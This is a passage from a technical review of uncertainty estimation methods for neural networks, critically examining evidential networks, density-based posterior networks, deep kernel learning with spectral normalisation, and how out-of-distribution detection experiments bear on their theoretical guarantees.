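No strictly proper rule of this kind exists. Suppose one person knows nothing about a coin and has the belief Dir(1, 1), while another has watched it for a long time and has the belief Dir(100, 100). Both expect heads with probability one half, so for both, the expected loss of any report is the average of its loss after heads and its loss after tails. The same reports are therefore best for both, and the loss can't make each person's own belief their only best report.

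The paper's theorem is stronger than this argument supports. It also excludes rules that are proper but not strictly proper, meaning that the true belief is one of several equally good reports. But with two classes, the squared error of the report's mean is such a rule, and it meets the theorem's first set of conditions. This mistake doesn't help evidential learning, because a loss that depends only on the mean doesn't reward reporting the right amount of evidence.

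The argument depends on the loss using only one label at a time, so a method whose target is a whole distribution can avoid it. Shen and colleagues trained 100 ordinary classifiers, each on a random 80% of the data, then trained one evidential network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. Its epistemic uncertainty fell as the training set grew, as it should. However, this network also outputs its Dirichlet parameters directly and learns them only at the training inputs, so the signs of its slopes still determine its uncertainty along a ray.

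### The Bayesian defence

The penalised loss has a Bayesian justification. Bissiri and colleagues (2016), whose result Bengs and colleagues use, showed that minimising an expected loss plus the KL divergence from a prior is a valid way to update beliefs. With log loss and λ = 1, this update follows Bayes' theorem exactly.

Carlotti and colleagues prove that, for evidential classifiers, minimising the loss is equivalent to variational inference, which approximates a Bayesian posterior with the closest member of a simpler family of distributions. In their version, a single network produces the approximation for every input. In the statistical model, each training example has its own class probabilities, drawn independently from the prior, and one observed label. The model raises the label's likelihood to the power ν, so the label counts as ν observations.

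This theorem counters the criticism that the loss is an arbitrary formula. The constant evidence also makes sense in this model, because each example has exactly one label regardless of how many other examples there are. But the equivalence holds only at the training inputs, because the loss is a sum over those inputs.

The Bayesian model draws the class probabilities independently for each example, so a label at one input carries no information about any other input. The exact posterior for a new example is therefore the prior, with a vacuity of 1 under a flat prior, however far the example is from the training data. A trained network's output differs from this posterior because the network's function extends smoothly from the training inputs to their surroundings. This extension makes the network useful as a classifier, but it comes from the architecture and the training procedure. The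 Bayesian derivation does not constrain it, and so gives no reason to expect high uncertainty far from the training data.

A more modest defence is that a detector only needs to rank inputs usefully, so evidence can be constant across the training distribution as long as it is lower on unfamiliar inputs. Shen and colleagues take this view and compare evidential models with energy-based detectors, which also train a total score towards a set level on familiar inputs. When they trained on CIFAR-10, detection improved as they reduced λ from 0.1 to 0.0001, which raises the target evidence from 10 to 10,000. Under this interpretation, evidence is a score to test empirically, and its value can't be read as a number of observations.

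### Putting a density back in

Carlotti and colleagues' own remedy keeps the form of the optimum but makes ν depend on the input. In a small neighbourhood of x, the expected number of training examples is proportional to N·p(x), where N is the size of the training set and p is the density of the inputs. They therefore replace ν with N·p(x), so that the Dirichlet parameter for class k is

αₖ + N · p(x) · P(k | x).

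A separately trained classifier supplies P(k | x), the probability of class k given the input. Posterior Network's evidence for the class is N·P(k)·p(x | k), the class count times the class density. By Bayes' theorem, this equals the density-informed method's N·p(x)·P(k | x) if every estimate is exact. Suppose there are 900 examples of one class and 100 of another, with densities of 0.01 and 0.04 at x. Posterior Network computes evidence of 9 and 4. The overall density is 0.013, so the density-informed method computes a total of 1,000 × 0.013 = 13 and divides it in the ratio 9 to 4.

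An error in one class density can change the class that Posterior Network predicts, whereas an error in the density-informed method's single density changes only how far the prediction moves towards the prior. The natural posterior network already had this advantage, because it too multiplies one density by a classifier's prediction. The density-informed method differs mainly in training the two parts separately and setting the total evidence to the number of training examples. Carlotti and colleagues didn't include the natural posterior network in their comparison.

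They prove that if the density and the classifier both converge to the truth as N grows, the predicted distribution concentrates on the true class probabilities at each input drawn from the training distribution. This fixes the failure the critics identified, since the remaining uncertainty goes to zero with more data. The theorem doesn't cover inputs far from the training data, but the earlier argument for posterior networks applies to them if the density is a Gaussian mixture on the features of a ReLU encoder.

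The implementation weakens the link between evidence and counting. Densities in hundreds of dimensions are too small for a computer to represent, so Carlotti and colleagues subtract the training set's average log-density from each log-density and divide by the standard deviation. They then use the exponential of the result in place of p(x). As a result, an input with an average log-density has evidence equal to N (40,000 for CIFAR-10), and the total evidence over the feature space no longer equals N.

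The limit along a ray still holds after this rescaling, but the evidence falls much more slowly. An image three standard deviations below the average still has evidence of about 2,000, which gives a vacuity of 0.005. The prior and the classifier have equal weight only when the evidence drops to 10, at 8.3 standard deviations below the average.

This may explain why the method ranks OOD images well but can still make confident predictions on them. Carlotti and colleagues measured the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and uniform ones, which is 0 for a uniform prediction and 0.9 for a fully confident one with ten classes. A network trained on CIFAR-10 averaged 0.11 on photographs of house numbers (SVHN) but 0.33 on CIFAR-100. An ensemble of five networks did worse, with 0.42 on SVHN and 0.52 on CIFAR-100.

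The table gives the AUC-ROC for four pairs of datasets. K-MNIST contains handwritten Japanese characters, and the last row uses spectra of astronomical objects.

| Training data | OOD data | Loss-trained network | Posterior Network | Ensemble | Density-informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | K-MNIST | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
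| Galaxies and quasars | Stars | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

The reported gap between the density-informed method and the loss-trained network is probably too large. In these CIFAR-10 experiments, the loss-trained network classified only 75% of ordinary test images correctly, with a standard deviation of 15 points across runs, so training evidently went badly in at least some runs. Shen and colleagues obtained an AUC-ROC of 0.96 with the same type of model on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Posterior Network also used a different encoder from the density-informed method, so its lower scores don't isolate the effect of the factorisation.

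Carlotti and colleagues suggest that Posterior Network does worse because it estimates densities on learned features instead of the inputs. But they also estimate densities on learned features for CIFAR-10 and the spectra, and fit a density to raw pixels only for MNIST.

Their ablations show more clearly that the detection comes from the density. AUC-ROC on CIFAR-10 fell to about 0.50 without the density, but stayed at 0.90 for CIFAR-100 and 0.97 for SVHN without the classifier. Removing the factor N necessarily left the ranking unchanged.

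## Keeping distances between inputs in the learned features

The ray guarantees don't specify how far an input must be from the training data before uncertainty becomes high. We can calculate that distance for a Gaussian process on raw inputs. The calculation would carry over to a deep kernel model if its encoder never shrank distances by more than a known factor.

Suppose inputs at distance d always have features at least m·d apart, for some fixed m above zero. Take an exact Gaussian process on those features with an RBF kernel, length-scale ℓ, prior variance 1, noise variance σ² and N training points. At an input that lies at least d from every training input, its variance is at least

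1 − (N/σ²)·exp(−m²d²/ℓ²).

With N = 50,000 and σ² = 0.1, this exceeds 0.9 once d is above 3.9ℓ/m. Unlike a ray guarantee, the bound gives a definite distance and holds in every direction. But it requires a value for m, which is usually zero for an ordinary encoder.

### Feature collapse

Feature collapse, in which an encoder maps clearly different inputs to nearly the same features, can occur even where the ray guarantee holds. For example, if the label depends only on the first of two input coordinates, an encoder might keep only that one, so that z = x₁. With a single noise-free training point at (1, 0) and a length-scale of 1, the variance is 0.98 at (3, 150) but zero at (1, 50), even though (1, 50) is 50 length-scales from the training point.

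Van Amersfoort and colleagues produced the same effect by training an encoder on two classes, each a Gaussian blob in a plane. They tracked where the encoder mapped a grid of unrelated points. An unconstrained encoder squeezed the whole plane onto a line and mapped one marked point, well away from both blobs, onto the features of a class. An encoder with skip connections and limits on its weights kept the points in roughly their original arrangement.

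They then trained deep kernel models on two interlocking crescents of data points. With a plain feed-forward encoder, the model's predictive uncertainty was low even far from the data. With the constrained encoder, it was low on the crescents and high between and around them.

### The argument for tracking distance

Liu and colleagues justify this goal with a game between a model and nature. Some inputs come from the training domain, where the model can learn the class probabilities, and others come from outside it, where the model has learned nothing and nature picks the probabilities that maximize its loss. The model is chosen to minimize its worst-case loss.

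The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and a vector with 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest. Outside the domain, the analysis assumes that the true class is whichever one makes the loss largest. A uniform prediction over ten classes has a loss of 0.90 whatever the true class is. A 99% prediction for one class has a loss near 0 if it is right but 1.98 if it is wrong. Any non-uniform prediction gives some class less than 10%, and its loss exceeds 0.90 if that class is the true one, so the uniform prediction has the smallest worst-case loss. Liu and colleagues prove the same for a broad family of scoring rules that includes log loss.

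If π is the probability that an input belongs to the training domain, the best prediction overall is

π · (learned prediction) + (1 − π) · (uniform prediction).

For example, if π is 0.7 and the learned probability of the top class is 0.9, the model should report 0.66. A natural posterior network already averages this way, with a weight based on its evidence in place of π.

Liu and colleagues conclude that distance awareness is necessary for good uncertainty, but the formula requires only π, which a density model or a classifier trained on OOD examples could estimate without measuring any distance. The uniform prediction also depends on assuming the worst case. In 2022, Liu and colleagues noted that the pickup trucks in CIFAR-100 resemble the trucks in CIFAR-10, so a non-uniform prediction would be sensible for them.

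Their formal definition of distance awareness is also flawed, because it requires uncertainty to be a monotonic function of the average squared distance to the training data. If the data form two tight, equal clusters at −5 and 5, this average is 50 at either cluster but only 25 at the empty midpoint, so uncertainty that grows with it would be lower in the gap than on the data. The 2022 version drops the square, which makes the average distance the same at the midpoint as at the clusters. A Gaussian process with an RBF kernel, their standard example of a distance-aware model, is more uncertain in the gap than at the clusters, so it meets neither version. The distance to the nearest training points would express the idea better.

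### The bound for residual networks

SNGP's encoder is meant to be bi-Lipschitz, meaning that the distance between the features of any two inputs lies between two fixed positive multiples of the distance between the inputs. The encoder is a residual network, so each block adds a correction g(x) to its input x, giving h(x) = x + g(x). The Lipschitz constant c of g is the largest factor by which g can scale the distance between two inputs.

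By the triangle inequality, one block satisfies

‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≥ ‖x − x′‖ − ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≥ (1 − c)·‖x − x′‖.

The same inequality gives an upper bound of (1 + c)·‖x − x′‖. The bounds on each block multiply, so an encoder of L blocks scales distances by a factor between (1 − c)ᴸ and (1 + c)ᴸ.

| c | Blocks | Lower factor | Upper factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.35 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.001 | 58 |
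| 0.9 | 10 | 0.0000000001 | 613 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 1,024 |

With c = 0.9 and ten blocks, m is 10⁻¹⁰, so the variance bound above takes effect only at a distance of 39 billion length-scales. Two colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, with values between 0 and 1, are never more than about 55 apart. Although the encoder is bi-Lipschitz, the bound therefore never takes effect for such images unless the length-scale is about a billionth or smaller.

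These factors are tight, because simple networks reach them. In one dimension, the block x + ReLU(−0.9x) multiplies every negative number by 0.1, so ten of these blocks in sequence multiply the distance between two negative inputs by exactly 10⁻¹⁰. The block x + ReLU(0.9x) reaches the upper factor on positive inputs.

Most pairs of inputs should stay much farther apart than in the worst case. A block brings two inputs closer only if its correction changes between them in roughly the opposite direction to their difference. If the change is perpendicular to that difference, the distance grows, by up to 35% for c = 0.9. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so skip connections tend to keep inputs apart in an untrained network, though training can remove this tendency.

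Liu and colleagues state the proposition for c ≤ 1, but their proof assumes c < 1. At c = 1, the lower factor is zero and the distance between different inputs can become zero. For example, x + ReLU(−x) equals ReLU(x), which maps every negative input to 0.

### The limits used in the experiments

The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. It is also an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of a layer with ReLU units. Spectral normalisation estimates this norm at every training step and scales the matrix down if the estimate exceeds a chosen limit. The proposition requires a limit that keeps c below 1 in every block.

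| Model and task | Encoder | Limit | Does it keep c below 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNGP, CIFAR images | Wide ResNet | 6 | No |
| SNGP, text | BERT | 0.95, on one layer only | No |
| DUE, CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 3 | No |
| DUE, toy problems | Residual network, 4 layers | 0.95 | Yes |
| DUE, effects of a treatment on infants | Residual network, 3 layers | 0.95 | Yes |

No image model in the table meets the requirement. A limit of 6 allows the one-dimensional block x + ReLU(−6x), which maps both −1 and 5 to 5. Each block of a Wide ResNet also contains two convolutions, so a limit of 6 on each allows a Lipschitz constant of 36, and a limit of 3 allows 9, before counting batch normalisation.

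Liu and colleagues recommend setting the limit to the smallest value that preserves the original model's predictive performance, and van Amersfoort and colleagues followed the same rule. A tight limit pushes each block towards the identity, which leaves the network little room to learn. Liu and colleagues also suspect that convolutions need a looser limit partly because the usual method doesn't control their true norm precisely. For most convolutions, the method in DUE underestimates the norm, so the true value can exceed the limit.

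Batch normalisation leaves another gap in the guarantee, because its rescaling can stretch distances considerably. In trained Wide ResNets, van Amersfoort and colleagues found Lipschitz constants of up to about 12 for these layers, and 95% of the individual channels had constants above 1. Unlike SNGP, DUE also constrains batch normalisation.

In the text model, Liu and colleagues constrained only the dense layer after BERT's transformer layers. That layer has no skip connection, so the constraint stops it from stretching distances too much but not from shrinking them. They left the transformer layers alone because they judged that pretraining already preserved distances well and that more regularisation might harm predictions.

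For the small DUE models, the constraint matches the theory, but the lower factors are only about 0.000006 for four blocks and 0.0001 for three, before counting the first linear layer. DUE's use of inducing points further weakens the guarantee, because the encoder's bound applies to distances between the features of actual inputs. Training can move an inducing point anywhere in feature space, including close to the features of an unfamiliar input.

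SNGP's layer normalisation would cause collapse even after a perfect encoder, because it discards the length of each feature vector.

### Fewer features than pixels

A tighter limit would not solve the problem for image encoders, because they output fewer numbers than they receive. A bi-Lipschitz map must be one-to-one, because two different inputs with the same features would be zero distance apart in feature space, below the required minimum. No continuous map from an open set in D dimensions into fewer than D dimensions is one-to-one.

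For ReLU encoders, this follows from the null space that V must have when H is smaller than D. For all continuous encoders, it follows from Brouwer's invariance of domain theorem, which states that a continuous one-to-one map between spaces of equal dimension sends open sets to open sets. If an encoder with H features were one-to-one, appending D − H zeros to its output would give a continuous one-to-one map into D dimensions. The image of that map would lie in an H-dimensional subspace, which contains no nonempty open subset of the full space, so no continuous encoder with H smaller than D can be one-to-one.

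Inputs that collapse to the same features can be very far apart. A version of the Borsuk–Ulam theorem implies that, for any continuous encoder with H < D, some image with at least D − H pixel values equal to 0 or 1 has exactly the same features as its photographic negative. The image and its negative are at least √(D − H) apart. DUE turns the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image into 640 features, so it gives identical features to some pair of images at least 49 apart, and the greatest possible distance is 55.

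Van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge that downsampling is not bi-Lipschitz and that DUE's uncertainty is therefore not guaranteed to be correct. In a Wide ResNet, the representation has fewer values than the input image only at the end, when the network averages each of 640 channels over an 8 by 8 grid, which discards where in the image each feature occurred. SNGP then reduces the 640 features to 128 with a random projection.

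The 2020 proposition did not mention dimension, but the 2022 version requires the input and feature spaces to have equal dimension. Liu and colleagues concede there that strict preservation of distance is "both impossible and likely undesirable" in practice, and they aim for approximate preservation instead.

### Distances between realistic inputs

It matters little if two images have the same features when both look like static. Liu and colleagues reply similarly that real data lie near a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space of all pixel values, and that the features need to preserve only meaningful distances on that surface.

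Features with fewer dimensions than the inputs can still keep different inputs apart. By Whitney's embedding theorem, a smooth surface of up to 320 dimensions fits into 640 dimensions without any two of its points coinciding. For a finite set of images, even a random linear projection can approximately preserve distances. With 60,000 images, the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma shows that a projection to about 530 dimensions can keep all squared distances within 50% of their original values. But the lemma requires the projection to be chosen independently of the data, so it does not cover an encoder trained on that data.

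These theorems show that a suitable encoder exists, but not that spectral normalisation produces one, because the proof of the proposition holds only up to the first step that reduces dimension.

A more serious difficulty is that OOD inputs may lie off the manifold. In the earlier example, if all realistic inputs lay on the horizontal axis, the encoder z = x₁ would preserve every distance between them but still give (1, 50) the same features as (1, 0). The reply therefore works only for unfamiliar inputs on the manifold, such as ordinary photographs of new kinds of object. It doesn't cover corrupted images or sensor faults.

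Pixel distance is also a poor measure of difference in meaning. Shifting a photograph sideways by a few pixels can change its pixel values more than replacing it with a different smooth picture. An encoder that preserved pixel distances would have to keep the shifted copy far from the original. Small changes to text can also matter a lot, since adding "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

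Liu and colleagues answer with a second proposition, that if meaningful distance is a stretched or compressed version of surface distance, then bounds on surface distance imply looser bounds on meaningful distance. The result is weak because its constants can differ for each pair of inputs, and some positive constants always work for any two inputs whose features differ and whose meaningful distance isn't zero. A useful guarantee would need the same constants for all pairs, which requires a limit on how much the two distances can differ.

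### How training encourages collapse

An encoder might preserve distances at the start of training and lose them later. Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk (2021), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, argue that the marginal likelihood, the usual training objective, encourages this. For regression, its logarithm is, up to a constant,

−½ log|K + σ²I| − ½ yᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y,

where y is the vector of observed outputs. The first term penalises complexity, and the second measures how well the model fits the data. Now write K + σ²I as s·A, where s is the kernel's overall scale and A contains everything else. Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives s = yᵀA⁻¹y/N. With this value, the fit term equals −N/2, whatever the encoder does.

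Ober and colleagues infer that training improves the objective mainly by reducing the complexity term. The determinant in that term shrinks as the training points become more correlated, and the encoder can increase their correlation by moving their features together. A standard kernel can do little to increase the correlation because it has only a few parameters, but an encoder with thousands of weights has far more freedom.

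Their toy experiment's results match the analysis. They trained a deep kernel model on 200 points from a curve, and in all five runs the fit term settled near −N/2 = −100. The fitted curve was jagged and extrapolated wildly, and the model treated almost all points as nearly perfectly correlated. The same network overfitted less when trained on squared error without a Gaussian process.

Wilson, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, object that the scale s is not fixed. It depends on the encoder and the data through yᵀA⁻¹y, so substituting it back leaves

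−(N/2)·log(yᵀA⁻¹y/N) − ½ log|A|,

and the first term still measures fit. If only the determinant mattered, they point out, ordinary Gaussian processes would always learn enormous length-scales and produce nearly straight lines, which they don't.

A calculation with two noise-free training points shows what each side gets right. The table gives the change in the log marginal likelihood from its value for uncorrelated points as the encoder moves the two points' features closer together.

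| Correlation | Outputs 1 and 1 | Outputs 1 and −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| 0.99 | +2.6 | −2.6 |
| 0.9999 | +5.0 | −5.0 |

The objective rewards merging inputs with the same output and penalises merging inputs with different outputs, in both cases without limit. Wilson and colleagues are therefore right that it does not favour correlating all inputs. But the reward is enough to cause collapse, because it favours an encoder that keeps only what predicts the output. Van Amersfoort and colleagues offer an informal proof that the marginal likelihood can grow without bound if the encoder can bring data points arbitrarily close together. Their proof treats the scale as fixed, so it holds only if those points have the same output.

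All these arguments are about training inputs. The objective does not involve OOD inputs, so it cannot directly push their features towards the training features. OOD inputs end up near the training features because they differ from the training data in ways the encoder has learned to ignore.

Ober and colleagues also trained deep kernel models on five standard regression datasets of real data. On most of them, training on the full dataset at every step made these models overfit more than ordinary networks. Small random batches generally reduced the overfitting, though they usually gave a worse value of the objective. For example, on a dataset about the energy use of buildings, the objective was 3.01 per data point with the full dataset and 1.21 with small batches.

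Image data showed a similar pattern. For a model that predicted people's ages from photographs of their faces, doubling the batch size from 100 to 200 improved the objective from 1.03 to 1.43 but lowered the test log-likelihood from −4.7 to −10.4. On CIFAR-10 with batches of 500, a model with a fixed pretrained encoder had a test log-likelihood of −1.07, compared with −1.45 for one that kept training the encoder. These experiments used ordinary test data, so they show that the objective is unreliable but don't measure collapse on OOD inputs.

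Averaging over many plausible settings of the encoder's weights, instead of choosing one, removed the problem on the toy curve. The averaged model was even more uncertain outside the data than a standard Gaussian process. On the face data, an approximate version raised the test log-likelihood from −6.9 to 0.42. But the model must store many sets of weights and run the encoder with each, so it loses the single-pass prediction that makes deep kernel learning attractive.

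Wilson and colleagues accept that training needs care, and suggest pretraining the encoder and perhaps freezing it, using weight decay, or using an objective that scores some of the data after conditioning on the rest. They dispute that small batches are necessary. None of their suggestions limits how much the encoder can shrink the distances between inputs.

### Whether the constraint helps

Even without a valid guarantee, the constraint might reduce collapse enough to be useful. The clearest test of spectral normalisation changes nothing else. In 2020, Liu and colleagues reported that adding it to a network with a Gaussian process output raised the AUC-PR for detecting house numbers (SVHN) from 0.976 to 0.990 after training on CIFAR-10, and from 0.876 to 0.923 after training on CIFAR-100. Their 2022 paper repeats the comparison with AUC-ROC:

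| Training data | OOD data | Without spectral normalisation | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.902 | 0.902 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.835 | 0.846 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.797 | 0.798 |

Every difference is within one standard deviation, possibly because a limit as loose as the one in the 2020 experiments seldom affects the weights. Training on artificially altered images helped more, raising the first score in the table from 0.964 to 0.978 without spectral normalisation.

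Van Amersfoort and colleagues report a much larger benefit for DUE, but their constrained models used a Wide ResNet, while the unconstrained ones used VGG-19, an older network without skip connections. The gap could come from the skip connections, spectral normalisation or the better network.

Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, varied the strength of the constraint. They trained small networks on handwritten digits, rotated the test images by up to 180 degrees, and measured how well uncertainty separated wrong predictions from right ones. For DUQ, an earlier method that penalises gradients to preserve distances, a stronger constraint went with worse results (a correlation of −0.83). The correlations were weaker for SNGP (0.58) and for DDU (−0.30), which fits Gaussian distributions to spectrally normalised features. Their signs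 are hard to interpret because a smaller setting means a stronger constraint in both methods. Results clearly improved with strength only for MIR (0.76), which has no distance constraint and instead trains the features to reconstruct the input.

Postels and colleagues conclude that the strength of a distance constraint does not correlate strongly with OOD detection or the quality of uncertainty under shift. They suspect that pixel distance is the wrong quantity to preserve. But the experiment may be unfair to spectral normalisation, because limiting the weights gives no lower bound on distance without skip connections. They describe the encoder as a multilayer perceptron and mention no skip connections.

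How a model computes uncertainty from its features also matters. Postels and colleagues used AUC-ROC to measure how well methods separate wrong predictions from right ones on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. SNGP reached 0.83 and DDU only 0.67, although both use spectral normalisation. An ordinary classifier's entropy reached 0.78. SNGP derives its uncertainty from its predictions, while DDU uses only the density of the features, and an unusual image isn't necessarily hard to classify.

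In *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods*, Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann (2023) separated the effect of skip connections from that of the full constraint in DUE and the natural posterior network. The full constraint reduced collapse on toy problems, but most of the reduction came from the skip connections. The full constraint could improve detection for models trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but gave no significant gain on CIFAR-100 or Camelyon, a set of microscope images of tissue. Training the features to reconstruct the input did not prevent collapse.

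The constraint also made classification less accurate when Charpentier and colleagues trained models on ordinary digits and tested them on coloured ones. Colour is irrelevant to which digit an image shows, so a classifier works best when its features leave colour out, but detecting that coloured digits are new requires features that include it. Preserving distances keeps colour in the features used for both tasks.

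Better features improved detection on CIFAR-100, where the constraint did not. With a larger residual network, DUE's average detection score was 80 without pretraining, 82 after pretraining on CIFAR-100 itself, and 90 after pretraining on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Pretraining puts no lower bound on distances, but it encourages the encoder to represent differences that the final task does not require.

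## What detection experiments show about the guarantees

Researchers usually support the ray guarantees with OOD detection scores. But these guarantees are about inputs infinitely far from the origin, so the scores can test them only if some test inputs are very far away. Ordinary images are not that far from the origin.

With pixel values between 0 and 1, a typical CIFAR-10 photograph is about 30 from the origin, and the most distant possible image is about 55 away. In their experiments with natural posterior networks, Charpentier and colleagues rescaled inputs to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, which puts a typical photograph about 55 from the origin and the most distant possible image about 117 away. With either scaling, the most distant valid image is only about twice as far out as a typical one.

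The exception is an image deliberately left unscaled. Raw pixel values run from 0 to 255, so skipping the division by 255 puts an image 255 times as far from the origin. Charpentier and colleagues included such images as one of four kinds of unfamiliar input. The other three were images from other datasets, images from classes or seasons they had left out of training, and CIFAR-10 photographs with added blur, noise and similar corruptions.

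### Scores for models trained on CIFAR-10

The table gives each model's AUC-PR, multiplied by 100, when inputs are ranked by the model's epistemic uncertainty. CelebA contains photographs of celebrity faces. The distilled ensemble is a single network that outputs Dirichlet parameters and is trained to reproduce the spread of an ensemble's predictions.

| Model | SVHN | CelebA | Unscaled images |
|---|---|---|---|
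| Natural posterior network | 77.8 | 76.9 | 94.9 |
| Posterior network | 79.2 | 75.8 | 92.3 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 82.5 | 74.2 | 89.2 |
| Dropout | 73.1 | 71.0 | 49.7 |
| Distilled ensemble | 81.8 | 75.9 | 15.8 |

These scores treat ordinary inputs as the positive class, so random guessing would score the percentage of test inputs that are ordinary. That is about 28% when the ordinary inputs are the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and the others are the 26,032 SVHN test images.

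On SVHN, the ordinary ensemble beat both networks that have a guarantee. On CelebA, the natural posterior network beat the ensemble, but by less than the network's variation across five runs (±3.4). Neither comparison tests the theorem, because all these images lie inside the box.

On unscaled images, the natural posterior network scored 6 points higher than the ensemble, but the ensemble's score varied by ±7.6. Their AUC-ROC values were almost equal, at 97.4 and 96.7. The near-perfect scores on unscaled data agree with the theorem, as Charpentier and colleagues say, but on CIFAR-10 a model their theorem does not cover did about as well.

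An AUC-ROC of 97.4 also means that in 2.6% of pairs, the natural posterior network assigned more evidence to the unscaled image than to the ordinary one. Some unscaled images may have received substantial evidence even at that distance, or some ordinary test images may have received almost none. A ranking can't distinguish these cases, and both are consistent with the theorem.

### Where models without a density fail

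The differences between the models are clearer on handwritten digits. After training on MNIST, both posterior networks scored 100 on unscaled images, where guessing scores about 50. Dropout scored 74.1 and the ensemble 66.5.

The ensemble is weak because class scores grow linearly, which makes each member almost certain of one class far along a ray. Charpentier and colleagues measured an ensemble's epistemic uncertainty by the variance, across members, of the probability of the winning class. If three members choose one class and two choose another, this variance is about 0.24, close to its maximum. If all five agree, it is nearly zero, and the unscaled image gets a lower uncertainty than an ordinary digit.

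The entropy of the averaged prediction did far worse. Its AUC-ROC on unscaled images was 11.8 for the ensemble and 15.2 for dropout, so in most pairs these models were more confident about the unscaled image. Hein and colleagues proved this overconfidence in the limit, and here it appears at a finite distance.

Networks that output Dirichlet parameters directly almost always rated OOD inputs as less uncertain than in-distribution ones. On MNIST, the distilled ensemble had an AUC-ROC of 4.6%, and a prior network, which learns from OOD examples during training, had 1.8%. The prior network's OOD examples were pictures of clothing. It detected ordinary clothing pictures perfectly but still failed on brighter inputs.

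The motor-fault data give an even cleaner case. Suppose a share π of the test inputs are ordinary and a model ranks every OOD input as more familiar than every ordinary one. Its AUC-PR is then

1 + (1 − π)·ln(1 − π)/π.

About 40% of the inputs in this test were ordinary, so the lowest possible score was 23.6. The prior network and the distilled ensemble both scored 23.6 on unscaled inputs, while both posterior networks scored 100. All the models shared the same encoder architecture. These reversals would be expected from the slopes of a network without a density. They are the best experimental support for the idea that tying evidence to a density is useful in practice, at least for unscaled inputs.

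### Regression ensembles have a ray guarantee too

The pattern changes when the model predicts a number. Charpentier and colleagues trained models to predict hourly bike rentals from weather and time of day. On unscaled inputs, the natural posterior network and the ensemble had an AUC-PR of 100 and dropout had 99.99, but the evidential regression of Amini and colleagues had only 35.

The way the ensemble's members extrapolate explains its perfect score. Far along a ray, member k predicts a mean of δsₖ + bₖ, with slope sₖ and offset bₖ, so the variance across members is roughly δ² times the variance of their slopes. If the slopes have a standard deviation of 0.1, the members' predictions differ by about 0.1 at δ = 1 and by about 25 at δ = 255. The variance goes to infinity as δ grows unless all the slopes are exactly equal. The same reasoning applies to dropout, because switching off different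 units changes the final slope.

Charpentier and colleagues are right that ensembles and dropout have no guarantee at extreme inputs in classification, where the probabilities level off, but they are too pessimistic about regression with a linear output layer. A regression ensemble of ReLU networks satisfies a ray guarantee under much the same conditions as a deep kernel model, and its variance has no upper limit. Successful detection on unscaled regression data therefore can't show that a density or a decaying kernel was necessary.

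Evidential regression failed on the unscaled bike data, with an AUC-ROC of 48 that varied by ±18 between runs. This variation suggests that some networks became more certain with distance from the training data and others less, as would happen if the signs of the model's three slopes determined the outcome. A larger experiment, in which models estimated the distance to each pixel in photographs of rooms, gave a similar result. On unscaled images, the natural posterior network and dropout scored 100 and evidential regression scored 56, though each model was run only once.

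### Perfect scores from bad models

A high score on unscaled inputs is also weak evidence that the rest of the model works well. Charpentier and colleagues report results for many variants of their network. One scored 100 on unscaled images but classified only 62% of MNIST digits correctly. Another also scored 100 on unscaled images and classified 99.3% of digits correctly, but it scored 68 on Japanese characters and 72 on pictures of clothing, where the version in the main comparison scored 99 or more.

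The most extreme example comes from the bike data, where a variant that used a Poisson distribution for the number of rentals had an average error of about 133,000 rentals per hour. The true figures are at most in the hundreds. The variant still scored 100 on the detection test with unscaled inputs. The theorem allows a model this inaccurate to score well, but that makes the test a poor way to choose between models.

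SNGP's results also show that a perfect score doesn't require the guarantee. In the same study, SNGP scored 100 on unscaled images after training on MNIST or on clothing, and 96.0 after training on CIFAR-10, slightly above the natural posterior network. These SNGP scores use the entropy of the prediction. SNGP's random cosines don't make its variance return to the prior value, but they keep its class scores bounded, because each score is a weighted sum of finitely many numbers between fixed limits. Bounded scores are enough to prevent the runaway confidence of a softmax classifier.

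### Left-out classes, seasons and corruptions

Inputs in the ordinary range give more useful evidence for density-based networks. Charpentier and colleagues left two of the eleven classes out of the motor-fault training data and used them as OOD inputs. The posterior network scored 92.6 and the natural posterior network 79.5, while the ensemble and dropout both scored 32.6, below the 40 that guessing gives. The left-out motors produce measurements of ordinary size, so the limit along a ray can't explain the gap. The densities must have been low at moderate distances.

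For bike rentals, they removed the date, month and season from the inputs, trained on summer data, and treated the other seasons as OOD. The table gives AUC-ROC × 100 for models that predict a normal distribution.

| Model | Winter | Spring | Autumn | Unscaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural posterior network | 88 | 69 | 72 | 100 |
| Ensemble | 82 | 67 | 68 | 100 |
| Dropout | 54 | 51 | 54 | 100 |
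| Evidential regression | 55 | 54 | 52 | 48 |

Dropout detected unscaled inputs perfectly but performed close to chance on every season. The natural posterior network detected winter data fairly well, presumably because cold days are rare in the summer data, but spring and autumn overlap with summer. An hour from a mild autumn afternoon may not differ meaningfully from the summer data, so a perfect score here would not necessarily be desirable.

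Charpentier and colleagues left CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet out of their CIFAR-10 tests because of the same doubt. They questioned whether images from these datasets are OOD, since both contain animals and vehicles like those in CIFAR-10. The choice is defensible, but it removes the hardest commonly used benchmark from the comparison.

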